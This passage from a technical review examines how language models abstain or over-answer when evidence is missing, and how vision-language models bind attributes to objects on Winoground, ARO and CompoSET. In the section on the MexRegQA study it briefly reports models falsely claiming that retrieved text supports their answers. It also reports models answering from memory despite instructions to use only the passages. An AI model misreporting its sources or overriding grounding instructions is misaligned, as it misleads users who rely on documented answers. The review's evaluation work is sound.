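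Turning reasoning on raised over-answering by 15 to 36 points in ten of the twelve comparisons. Over-answering hardly changed for Qwen3.5-2B, and it fell for Qwen3.5-9B, which ended up with the best strict accuracy in the test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning caused the increase, because it often rewards correct answers and treats an abstention as a failure. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why over-answering fell for Qwen3.5-9B and rose for the 4B and 27B versions. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because every configuration was prompted to write out its reasoning before answering, and "off" means only that the built-in mode was off.

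Most over-answering does not appear to come from correctly remembered facts. In the family averages, only 15 to 41% of the answers given without evidence matched the reference answer. Leakage did grow with model size in most families, as one would expect if larger models remember more. But in the Qwen3.5 family, switching reasoning on raised over-answering from 35.3% to 46.6% while leakage fell from 8.8% to 6.9%, so few of the extra answers can have been correctly remembered facts.

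### "Catalan" and "Spanish"

One part of PFaithBench uses passages that contradict the real world. In one, the singer Camila Cabello was born in Havana and her native language is Catalan. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Catalan", with a remark in its reasoning that this was odd given her birthplace. When the sentence about her language was removed, it answered "Spanish".

The first answer can only have come from the passage. The model supplied the second answer itself when the passage no longer settled the question. This is how the hypothetical mixed model described earlier behaves: it passes pairs in which the evidence is edited but fails pairs in which it is removed.

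Zhang and colleagues call this a typical case of leakage, but by their own formula it isn't one. The reference answer is "Catalan", so "Spanish" counts as wrong, and therefore as over-answering without leakage. The same scoring affects the averages. One Llama 3.1 8B model, trained only on questions with sufficient evidence, answered 99.6% of the questions without evidence in both the true-to-life part of the test and its counterfactual version. Measured leakage was 30.0% in the first and 1.8% in the second, but the model presumably remembered about as much in both, since they ask the same questions. The measure can also overstate what a model remembers, because it counts lucky guesses. Some of the source questions ask for a comparison, and a model that guesses which of two films is older will be right about half the time.

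The model also may not have drawn "Spanish" from memory of Cabello. It reasoned that she was born in Havana, which the passage states, and that Cubans speak Spanish. Many readers would accept that inference in conversation. It goes too far when the instruction is to use only the passage, but it is a milder fault than inventing an answer, and the category of over-answering does not distinguish between them.

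### Teaching a model to abstain

Training can reduce over-answering, though it is easy to teach the wrong lesson. Zhang and colleagues rewarded models for abstaining without evidence and for answering correctly with it. In some runs they drew the two kinds of example from different sources, so that, for instance, every question needing several passages came with its evidence and every single-passage question came without. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B give over-answering first and over-abstention second, in percent:

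| Training examples | Multi-passage questions | Single-passage questions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6 / 6.5 | 45.4 / 6.0 |
| Evidence only for multi-passage questions | 63.4 / 2.6 | 1.4 / 61.7 |
| Evidence only for single-passage questions | 3.3 / 95.6 | 83.2 / 1.1 |
| Both versions of every question | 18.1 / 10.6 | 13.7 / 7.7 |

In the two middle rows, the model learned which kind of question to answer, and its decision depended little on whether the answer was present. An ordinary test of abstention could miss this if it drew its answerable and unanswerable questions from the same two sources. Training on both versions of each question removes the shortcut, because the question alone no longer predicts which response will be rewarded. Strict accuracy rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on multi-passage questions and from 39.5% to 75.3% on the others.

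The proportion of answerable to unanswerable training examples also matters. Both Llama models answered nearly everything after training on answerable examples alone, and strict accuracy fell to zero after training on only unanswerable ones. A roughly even split gave the best results.

*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Training on answers alone gave the highest scores on ordinary question answering, but also a 24.8% rate of unsupported answers on answerable questions. Training that also covered insufficient evidence lowered that rate to 8.3%. Choosing a model by its ordinary scores alone would therefore favor the one that gives more unsupported answers.

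### Removing the sentences a model cites

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) delete whatever evidence the model cites, whereas PFaithBench fixes in advance what to remove. The model reads a claim and a document, gives a verdict and cites the sentences it says it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four rounds in all. They call this Fact-Ablated Evaluation. Every claim starts out as supported or refuted, and the model should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence for that verdict is gone.

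Let a₀ be the accuracy with the full document and aᵣ the share of claims that still get the original correct verdict after r rounds. The three measures are:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

end-state retention = 1 − a₄/a₀

ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

Higher is better on all three measures, including the confusingly named "retention". Llama 3.1 8B started with 83.1% accuracy on FEVER. Its immediate sensitivity of 43.8% means that about 47% of claims still got the original verdict after one round, and its end-state retention of 67.9% means that about 27% still did after four. Its ideal offset was 62.8%, but that measure is flawed because it doesn't divide by the starting accuracy, a₀, so a model that got every claim wrong from the start would score 100%.

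The next table gives immediate sensitivity, then end-state retention, both in percent. FEVER and Climate-FEVER check claims against Wikipedia, while SciFact and Check-COVID use scientific sources.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 / 78 | 63 / 99 | 75 / 97 | 66 / 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75 / 98 | 76 / 98 | 74 / 97 | 71 / 96 |
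| Qwen2.5 32B | 67 / 95 | 74 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 69 / 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 / 68 | 48 / 93 | 37 / 73 | 45 / 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 11 / 11 | 10 / 15 | 4 / 8 | 9 / 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL | 99 / 100 | 92 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 93 / 100 |

Deng and colleagues propose REAL, a method that trains a model on each FEVER claim twice, once with the full document and the correct verdict as the target, and once with the supporting sentences removed and "not enough information" as the target. Because annotators often mark only some of the sentences that support a claim, Deng and colleagues use three other language models to find more and add those chosen by majority vote.

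Ordinary fine-tuning and REAL reached almost the same accuracy on FEVER with the full document, 96.2% and 95.7%, but ordinary fine-tuning did far worse after one round of evidence removal. This is not very surprising, because Deng and colleagues left out all claims originally labeled "not enough information", so the model's training data included no case in which abstaining was right. The same was true of the Llama models that Zhang and colleagues trained only to answer.

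REAL's result is impressive mainly because it carried over to three datasets the model had not trained on. But the model's training deleted sentences from the evidence, just as the test does, and other ways of weakening the evidence could give different results. With full evidence on Climate-FEVER, REAL scored 74.9%, better than the untrained Llama's 69.4% but well below the 84.5% of ordinary fine-tuning. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since every claim has a definite verdict and abstaining counts as an error.

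### How much of the persistence is memory?

The figures from Deng and colleagues don't really support their conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence. In 12 of the 16 off-the-shelf results (all except the Llama row), the model lost over half of its correct verdicts after the first removal. By the fourth round, the loss was at least 93% in 13 of the 16.

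The gradual decline also suggests that some documents repeat their evidence, and that the repeats run out as sentences are removed. Removing sentences wouldn't make a model forget a fact it had memorized. If a document states something three times and the model cites one of those sentences, the original verdict is still correct after that sentence is removed. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. But memory could also produce a decline if models become more likely to abstain as the document shrinks, so the curve can't distinguish between the two explanations.

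In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed sentences or phrases from the evidence and asked annotators whether the rest was still enough. They looked at 200 cases in which three older models all kept their verdict after a sentence of FEVER evidence was removed. In 81 of them, the annotators thought the models were right to keep it, because the sentence was irrelevant or the remaining text repeated its content. Across all datasets and both kinds of removal, the annotators thought the models were right in 570 of 1,000 such cases. When all three models gave up their verdict, the annotators agreed that information was missing in 972 of 1,000 cases. A changed verdict was therefore a reliable sign of missing evidence, but an unchanged verdict was a much less reliable sign that the models had overlooked a gap.

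A model can also cite the wrong sentence, so that removing the cited sentence leaves the one it used in place. Llama 3.1 8B found only 69% of the annotated evidence on FEVER. But poor citation can't explain the results of ordinary fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model found 85%, about as much as REAL, and still kept its verdicts when the evidence was removed.

Deng and colleagues offer two kinds of internal evidence for stored knowledge. They recorded which neurons were most active when a model checked claims with a document and when it checked them from memory, and 73.3% of the neurons overlapped. They interpret the neurons specific to the memory condition as a sign of stored knowledge that may compete with the evidence. This is weak evidence. A large overlap is expected because both tasks involve reading a claim and producing a verdict, and some differences are expected because only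 one prompt contains a document. The researchers didn't switch off any of these neurons to see whether the verdict changed.

The other evidence concerns the model's internal state just before it answers. As sentences were removed, the state of Llama without REAL training moved toward its state with no document. After REAL training, it moved less. Some movement is expected whatever the model remembers, because a document that loses sentences becomes more like no document. The REAL model also read shortened documents, so shortening alone doesn't explain why the two models differed. They might have differed only because one was about to abstain and the other was not. A more direct check would be to get the model's verdict on each claim without any document and see whether the persistent verdicts are mostly on claims it already knew.

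### What the removal leaves behind

Whether a model stops answering also depends on the text that remains. In EviScope, Deswal's set of question quartets, the "insufficient" version keeps only passages on other subjects. A question about the year of the Sichuan earthquake might come with text about *To Kill a Mockingbird* and Beyoncé. With a plain prompt, all three models Deswal tested, two of them small, abstained on all 40 questions. On PFaithBench, where the passage stays on topic and lacks only the answer, far larger models kept answering.

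*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares what models do when the supporting legal passage is replaced with random passages and when it is replaced with passages a search method chose as related to the question. Models correctly refused to answer 95% of the time with random passages and 74 to 77% of the time with related ones. The test with related passages is much closer to what happens when a real search fails.

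Sometimes the remaining text contains part of the answer. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tests this with questions such as which disease a drug treats. One version of the text deletes every sentence that names the disease, and another replaces the name with a broader category, for example "hyperlipidemia" for "familial hyperlipidemia". Neither version identifies the specific disease, yet three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained 17.4 points less often when the text named the category. On questions about which species eat or pollinate which, the gap was 27.7 points. A test that deletes whole sentences will therefore overstate how well models notice a missing detail.

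Rayeed and colleagues tried to fix this with a prompt that told the models to abstain if the page named only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease, which reduced correct answers by 6.3 points. The prompt made the models more cautious in general, and only slightly better at telling the two kinds of page apart.

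When Deswal asked models to classify the evidence first, the two small models got worse. Qwen2.5 7B got fewer full quartets right, and after the evidence was removed it correctly abstained on only 8 of 40 questions, down from all 40. Fifteen of its quartets got worse and one got better. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 37.5% of quartets fully right to 10% for a different reason. It still abstained on 36 of the 40 questions without support, but it now answered 31 of the 40 conflicting versions as if the sources agreed.

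### When is it wrong to answer from memory?

One objection is that all these tests penalize useful answers. A person who asks when an earthquake happened usually wants the year, even if the search didn't find the right page. The correct use of memory can also be hard to define. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) includes a condition in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one in a passage, and the model is supposed to abstain. The passage may give no sign of the change, so the model might need to remember the true answer to notice it. Under PFaithBench, using that same memory to fill a gap would count as leakage.

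As with edited evidence, whether a model should answer from memory depends on the instruction. PFaithBench tells models to use only the passages and not to guess, and Deng and colleagues tell them to verify the claim strictly against the evidence. Under such instructions, an answer from memory is an error even if it is true, because the user has asked what the documents establish. A lawyer checking a contract needs the model to answer only from the documents, and so does anyone relying on an agent not to act without the decisive record. Without the instruction, answering from memory seems fine as long as the model makes clear where the answer came from. PFaithBench has no separate category for such answers, and its judge counts a concrete answer as an answer even after a disclaimer.

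PFaithBench also includes no closed models. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026), a working paper, covers some of the newer ones, using questions about financial regulation, nearly all of it Mexican. On 98 questions whose evidence contained the full answer, eleven models got between 95 and 98 right, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, which got all 98. Hu and colleagues then tested ten of the models, all except Fable 5, without the evidence and allowed them to abstain. Their scores fell to between 16 and 36, with Sonnet 5 at 22.

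The prompt also changed when the evidence was removed, because the first prompt required an answer. But on questions that never had any evidence, the same change clearly affected only two of the ten models, by 12.5 and 10.7 points. That is too little to explain drops of 63 to 81 points, so the models with those drops were plainly getting most of their answers from the text. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how often a model without evidence abstained rather than made up an answer.

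The same work shows that a model's memory can be useful. On 56 questions for which the search had found nothing, and with a prompt that required an answer, accuracy ranged from 34% to 89%, with Fable 5 the best at 50 right. Refusing all of these questions would not have helped users who wanted the answer and could check it. In several other cases where the retrieved text lacked the answer, a model answered correctly and marked the answer as coming from outside the documents.

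Hu and colleagues classified 314 responses from nine models, again without Fable 5, to 35 questions whose retrieved text contained only part of the answer or none of it. In 38% of the responses, the model claimed that the text supported an answer it did not contain. Sonnet 5 did this least often, 7 times. Only 9% of responses were abstentions, which is unsurprising because the prompts demanded an answer. The false claims of support are harder to excuse, because no prompt asked the models to misreport their source. A language model assigned these labels and no human has checked them, so the percentages are rough.

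## Can vision-language models tell which attribute or role belongs to which object?

Swap pairs test binding more directly than editing or removing evidence does. Researchers have often used them with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In these tests, the evidence is a picture and the claim is a caption describing which object is red or who is chasing whom.

### How CLIP scores a caption

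CLIP is a dual encoder, meaning it has one encoder for images and another for text, and neither has access to the other's input. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and the score for an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Dual encoders suit image search because a search engine can compute the vectors for a large collection once and compare every new query with them.

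In training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions and computes all N × N scores. Write S_jk for the score of image j with caption k, and τ for a scaling constant. The loss for image j is

−log [ exp(S_jj / τ) / Σ_k exp(S_jk / τ) ]

A second term does the same for each caption across the images. The loss is low when each image scores much higher with its own caption than with the others in the batch.

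The other captions usually describe very different pictures. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, those two words are enough to match it to its image. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "the grass is eating the horse".

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, shuffled the words of the captions in two standard retrieval datasets and found that most models still matched images with captions nearly as well. Cutting the images into as many as nine pieces and rearranging them also reduced performance only slightly. So a model can do well at retrieval without using word order, although nothing in the training prevents it from learning to use it.

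### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and found the photographs in the Getty Images collection.

A model scores all four combinations of image and caption. Suppose it gives the lightbulb item these scores, which are invented:

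| | Image 1: plants around a bulb | Image 2: bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1: plants surrounding a lightbulb | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Caption 2: lightbulb surrounding plants | 0.30 | 0.34 |

An item passes the text score if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. This item passes, since 0.31 is higher than 0.30 and 0.34 is higher than 0.33. An item passes the image score if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other image. This item fails, because caption 1 scores 0.33 with the wrong image and 0.31 with the right one. It therefore also fails the group score, which requires passing both.

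The original results, in percent of items passed, were:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| VinVL, the best model on the group score | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.5 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Chance | 25 | 25 | 16.7 |

No model beat chance on the group score. Only one model passed the lightbulb item, by a margin of 0.00013. Most models passed none of the items whose two photographs came from the same series. Thrush and colleagues interpret this as the models always favouring one image or one caption.

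Some Winoground items are hard for reasons other than binding, so a model that fails them may not have failed to bind. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a picture of a zebra. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or barely grammatical text.

### Chance levels and best matching

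A model scores below chance on the group score if it passes fewer than 1/6 of the items. It passes an item exactly when both correct image-caption pairs score higher than both wrong ones. If the four scores are random, all 24 rankings are equally likely, and four of them put the correct pairs on top (two orders for the correct pairs times two for the wrong pairs), so chance is 4/24, or 1/6. Chance is 1/4 for text and 1/4 for image, but these can't be multiplied to get 1/16 because both results depend on the same four scores.

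In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that the group score underestimates models. They propose adding up the two scores in each possible pairing of images with captions, and passing the model on an item if the correct pairing has the larger sum. A model that scored at random would pass half the time. The lightbulb item now passes, because the correct pairing totals 0.31 + 0.34 = 0.65 and the other totals 0.33 + 0.30 = 0.63.

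OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75 to 91.38, above the human score of 85.5. SigLIP-B16, a dual encoder similar to CLIP, rose from 10.25 to 67, and a version of CLIP rose from 7.25 to 60.

To see why, it helps to split the four scores into parts. Any four scores fit this pattern:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | m + α + β + δ | m + α − β − δ |
| Caption 2 | m − α + β − δ | m − α − β + δ |

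Here m is the average score, α is the model's bias towards caption 1 whatever the image, β is its bias towards image 1 whatever the caption, and δ measures how far it favours the correct combinations. Comparing the cells gives the conditions for passing:

- text score: δ > |α|
- image score: δ > |β|
- group score: δ > |α| and δ > |β|
- best matching: δ > 0

In the invented example, α is 0, β is −0.015 and δ is 0.005. The model responds to the difference in meaning, but its general bias toward the second photograph is three times as strong.

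Best matching cancels both biases. The additive and feature-matching scorers described earlier both have δ = 0 on a perfect swap, so neither can score above chance. Zhu and colleagues are therefore right that a group score below chance doesn't show that a model is insensitive to word order. Their results suggest that δ is positive more than half the time, even for CLIP.

The new scores still overstate the models' ability, because the score expected from guessing has risen from 17% to 50%. If a model reliably gets a share k of the items right and guesses the rest, its best-matching score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 67 therefore corresponds to k = 34%. For CLIP, which scored 60, k is 20%, and for GPT-4.1 k is about 83%.

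### Is GPT-4.1 better than people at Winoground?

The human score comes from a harder task than best matching. Crowd workers saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched, and each combination's score was the share of workers who said yes. Nobody told the workers that the two captions and two images paired off one to one, which best matching assumes. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together.

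On one of the items that the crowd workers failed, all ten accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs, although the experts had intended it for only one. The workers favoured the right photograph for the other caption. The tie on the first caption adds the same amount to both totals, so their preference on the other caption would be enough to pass the item under best matching.

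Every item that passes the group score also passes best matching, so the human best-matching score is at least 85.5, the human group score, and probably higher. Comparing GPT-4.1's best-matching score of 91.38 with 85.5 therefore understates human performance. When both are measured by the raw group score, GPT-4.1 is about 16 points behind humans.

Winoground's group score is closer than best matching to checking a claim against evidence. A model passes an item exactly when some threshold would accept both correct image-caption pairs and reject both wrong ones. A system that checks one caption against one image needs a threshold like this, and it can't use a second pair to cancel its biases. There is still a case for best matching, since Winoground's stated task is to match two images with two captions.

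Zhu and colleagues also show that fine-tuning a model on its own pairings can raise its raw group score to the best-matching level. This doesn't answer the objection, because the model could produce those pairings only under the assumption that they were one to one.

The full method, test-time matching, trains a model on its most confident pairings, lowers the confidence threshold and repeats. It raised SigLIP-B16 from 67 to 72.5. It also produced relative gains of up to 85.7% on What's Up, a test of spatial words with four captions per image. The two ways of scoring coincide on that test, so the self-training improves results independently of the change in scoring.

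Another experiment removed the groups and matched all of Winoground's images with all of its captions at once. SigLIP-B16 got 44.4% right, far above its raw group score. But this is little evidence of binding, because a model that always found the right group and then picked one of its two captions at random would get about 50%.

### Raw scores since then

The table below gives raw group scores, including scores for some newer models. The generative models produce text and process the image and caption together, while the dual encoders compress them separately.

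| Model | Type | Raw group score on Winoground |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | generative | 69.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | generative | 62.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | generative | 27.5 |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M | dual encoder | 15.2 |
| Chance | | 16.7 |

The Qwen and LLaVA scores come from Bhattacharya's *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026). Qwen's score rose to 66.0 when it first picked the relevant relations from a list of who does what in the captions, then judged the match. Bhattacharya gives chance as 6.3%, which is the 1/16 error, but this doesn't affect the models' scores.

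Qwen may get some items right without identifying who does what. It still scored 22.3, somewhat above chance, when Bhattacharya hid both the subject and the object in the captions. The table includes none of the strongest generative models of late 2026, so the best raw score today is probably higher. The dual encoders have improved much less since 2022.

### ARO and NegCLIP

Winoground has only 400 items and mixes many kinds of difficulty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built ARO, which has over 50,000 cases and tests attributes, relations and word order separately. In each case, the model must pick the correct caption for a single image.

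The attribute test has 28,748 cases. In each, the model chooses between two captions for an image, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and the same caption with "crouched" and "open" in each other's place. CLIP got 62% right, where guessing would give 50%. BLIP, which processes the image and caption jointly, got 88%.

The relation test has 23,937 cases, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and its reverse. Most models scored near or below chance. In that example, BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%, so its good result on attributes did not carry over to roles.

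In the order tests, the model chooses between a real caption and four scrambled ones. One scrambled version of "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" is "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". Chance accuracy is 20%. CLIP got 46% on captions from the COCO dataset and 59% on those from Flickr30k.

Ordinary training batches rarely contain captions with the same words, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues made some by swapping nouns, adjectives or other phrases in each COCO caption. They added these hard negatives to the batches, along with images similar to the ones already there, and fine-tuned CLIP to score each image higher with its real caption than with the swapped one. They call the resulting model NegCLIP.

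| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 71 |
| Relations | 50 | 63 | 81 |
| Order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 86 |
| Order, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 91 |

NegCLIP lost little on ordinary image classification and retrieval. Its largest gains were on the order tests, where the wrong captions most resemble the scrambled ones it was trained on, and it gained only nine points on attributes. But a model can pass many of these test cases by rejecting odd captions without checking the image. For example, "The grass is eating the horse" is wrong for almost any picture. A later test, SugarCrepe, was designed to fix this weakness.

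### Recognizing a part and keeping track of it

A model that scores higher on full captions may have become better at recognizing individual objects and attributes, or better at handling several of them together. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two possibilities. They break each caption into short statements, each about one object, attribute or relation, and test the same change in both the statement and the full caption. For instance, a model must prefer "There is a sofa in the image" to "There is a chair in the image", and then prefer the full caption with "sofa" to the same caption with "chair".

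Recognition is accuracy on the short statements. The integration gap is the share of that accuracy lost in the full caption:

gap = 1 − (accuracy in full captions / recognition)

| Model | Recognition, % | Integration gap, % |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.5 | 2.3 |
| NegCLIP | 72.8 | 3.0 |
| CE-CLIP, also trained on hard negatives | 72.6 | 3.7 |
| CLIC, trained on combined images and captions | 70.8 | −0.8 |
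| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 86.1 | 1.8 |

NegCLIP improved recognition by 3.3 points, though its gap widened slightly. It still scored roughly 2.7 points higher than CLIP on full captions, so the wider gap doesn't mean the training made it worse. CE-CLIP gained the most on SugarCrepe among the CLIP variants, but its gap widened more than NegCLIP's. The four generative models recognized 86 to 90% of the parts and had gaps below 2%.

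Across the 15 models, accuracy fell mainly when captions had more parts of the type being tested. Adding attributes made a wrong attribute harder to detect, while adding objects or relations had little effect and sometimes helped. The effect of extra attributes remained strong in the generative models. This looks like a binding problem, because several attributes have to share one representation.

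However, the test never requires a model to bind details to objects. Gandhi and colleagues replace one part of a caption and discard replacements that already occur in the annotated scene. If the caption says "chair" and the scene has no chair, a model that detects features perfectly but can't bind them will reject both the short and the full version, so its gap will be zero. The generative models' small gaps therefore show that they can find one wrong detail in a long caption, but not that they can match each detail to the right object.

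### Edits and swaps in the same scene

*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) offers a more direct comparison than Winoground. Winoground's paired photographs usually show different scenes, so a model may respond to differences unrelated to the caption. CompoSET starts with 80 generated scenes, and an image model changes one thing at a time to produce 1,776 pairs. On average, 8% of pixels differ within a pair, compared with about 97% in Winoground. One of the researchers checked every pair and discarded 22% of the attempts.

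Some changes are edits, such as turning a red tin blue. Others are swaps, in which two objects exchange colours or materials. Both use Winoground's group score, and the chance level is 16.7% throughout:

| Model | All pairs | Colour edit | Colour swap | Material edit | Material swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| NegCLIP | 7.0 | 30.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
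| SigLIP-2 SO400M | 13.9 | 36.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 | 2.6 |
| DreamLIP | 13.7 | 52.4 | 18.6 | 12.2 | 3.0 |

All 22 dual encoders scored below chance overall. They did better on edits than on swaps for both colour and material. All 22 scored at least 17% on colour edits, but 21 of them scored 5.8% or less on colour swaps. The exception was DreamLIP, which was trained on detailed captions split into several shorter ones, and even it scored only about chance on colour swaps, at 18.6%.

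NegCLIP, which was made by training CLIP B/32 on hard-negative captions, scored 7.0 on edited images, up from 4.4 for CLIP B/32. Delisle and Perona conclude that this training does not transfer to edited images, because NegCLIP scored below another CLIP model. But that model divides images into smaller patches and trained on different data, so CLIP B/32 is the fairer comparison. The gain over CLIP B/32 was ten points on colour edits and only one on colour swaps. Even though NegCLIP trained on swapped captions, it mainly got better at noticing a changed colour rather than at telling which object has it.

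They also read the very low swap scores as a sign that the encoders prefer the wrong assignment. The scores don't show this, because an item also fails when a bias towards one caption or image outweighs a small preference for the correct assignment. If the encoders did prefer the wrong assignment, the best-matching score would fall below 50%.

The biases may also explain why the easier task differs between the two tests. On Winoground, CLIP was much better at choosing a caption for an image than an image for a caption. On CompoSET, all 22 encoders were better at choosing the image. CompoSET's paired images are nearly identical, so an encoder is unlikely to strongly favor one regardless of the caption, whereas Winoground's paired photographs differ enough to allow such a preference.

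CompoSET is also difficult for reasons other than binding. Its scenes contain about 20 objects on average, and the edits can be small. The encoders in the table scored at most 2% on changes in transparency, which involve no swap. The difference between an encoder's scores on edits and swaps of the same attribute is therefore better evidence about binding than its overall score.

Delisle and Perona also tested three generative models on 200 of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12.0%. These models made four separate two-way choices instead of giving four similarity scores. Four independent guesses would all be right 1/16 of the time, so chance here is about 6%, and even the two lower scores are probably better than guessing.

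Some of the models' errors came from the test format. When choosing between images, Gemini was right 76.5% of the time if the correct one came first and 30% if it came second. Delisle and Perona ran every question in both orders to balance this out, but a model that favours one position will still fail many pairs, however well it can distinguish the images. All three models are behind the best of late 2026, and their overall scores combine edits with swaps, so these scores don't show how well current models bind.

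A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model misread a colour, invented it or took it from another object. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces a test for attributes taken from another object, with 9,580 questions about 524 images that contain several objects of the same kind. The test records whether a wrong answer names an attribute visible on one of the other objects of that kind, and how far away that object is.

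## Do vision models lack binding information, or fail to use it?

A model that fails a swap pair may never have encoded which colour went with which shape, or it may have encoded this and lost it when comparing the image with the caption. The first problem requires a better encoder, but a better comparison may be enough to fix the second. Koishigarina and colleagues tried to find out which explanation applies to CLIP, which chose between correct and swapped captions at close to chance.

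### Reading colours from CLIP's vectors

They trained linear probes on CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors separately. Each probe dealt with one kind of object. The cube probe, for example, received the vector for a scene with a cube and one other shape, and predicted the cube's colour. On three synthetic datasets, the probes were 95 to 99% accurate on image vectors and 99 to 100% accurate on caption vectors.

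The 12% or so expected from guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline, because a probe could exceed it by detecting only which colours are present. In CLEVR, one of the datasets, such a probe would be right 56% of the time, since it would have to guess between two colours except in the one scene in eight where both objects have the same colour. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to list the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions, lower than probes on CLIP, so CLIP's vectors carry more binding information than training on colours alone would produce.

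The image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% as the number rose towards ten, while the caption probes' stayed above 80%.

### Lining up the two encoders

The image and caption vectors can both contain the binding even when comparing them misses it. Suppose both encoders store the shared features in the same coordinate, but each stores the binding in a different one. Let b be +1 if the image shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and −1 if the colours are swapped. Define b′ the same way for the caption.

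image vector = (1, b, 0)

caption vector = (1, 0, b′)

The dot product of these vectors is always 1, whether or not the caption is right. If a matrix moves the caption's third coordinate to the second position, the product becomes 1 + b·b′, which is 2 for a correct caption and 0 for a swapped one.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix A to do this for CLIP's real vectors. Their method, LABCLIP, leaves both encoders unchanged and replaces the usual score with

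image vector · (A × caption vector)

Training starts with the matrix that changes nothing and uses swapped captions as hard negatives.

| Dataset | CLIP picks the right caption, % | With the matrix, % |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 94 |

The directions used by the image and caption probes also became much more similar, with cosine similarity rising from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78. This is good evidence that CLIP had binding information that its own comparison of images and captions did not use. The matrix also improved scores on ARO and slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects. The ARO improvement is weaker evidence because a model can pass many ARO cases by rejecting odd captions.

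These tests used new scenes but not new objects. CLEVR has 24 coloured shapes, and each appears in 16 of the 192 possible two-object combinations, so the training scenes almost certainly included all 24. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) examined colour-shape combinations that are missing from training.

They first found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. Such a sum can preserve binding only if the vector for "red cube" is more than a red part plus a cube part. Otherwise, swapping two objects' colours would leave the total unchanged. When they subtracted the colour and shape parts from image vectors, probes still identified objects with 85% accuracy, down from 96%. Subtracting the whole object vectors reduced accuracy to 1%.

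They then trained a small network to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of colours and shapes, leaving some combinations out. For scenes made only of left-out combinations, the predicted image vectors usually contained the right individual features, but probes identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned many of its object vectors case by case. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the image and caption encoders therefore learned different codes, which would explain the failed comparison. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

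Using two separate encoders doesn't make the failure inevitable. Similar models trained from scratch on synthetic scenes identified new combinations almost perfectly once their training covered enough of the possible objects. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%.

### Measuring binding in bits

Probe accuracy is hard to compare across scenes with different numbers of objects. Huang and colleagues therefore measure binding in bits. Let O be the object code, which lists the combinations of features present in a scene, and let Z be the model's representation of that scene. The binding information in Z is

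I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For two equally likely scenes with swapped colours, H(O) is one bit, which a list of features does not reduce.

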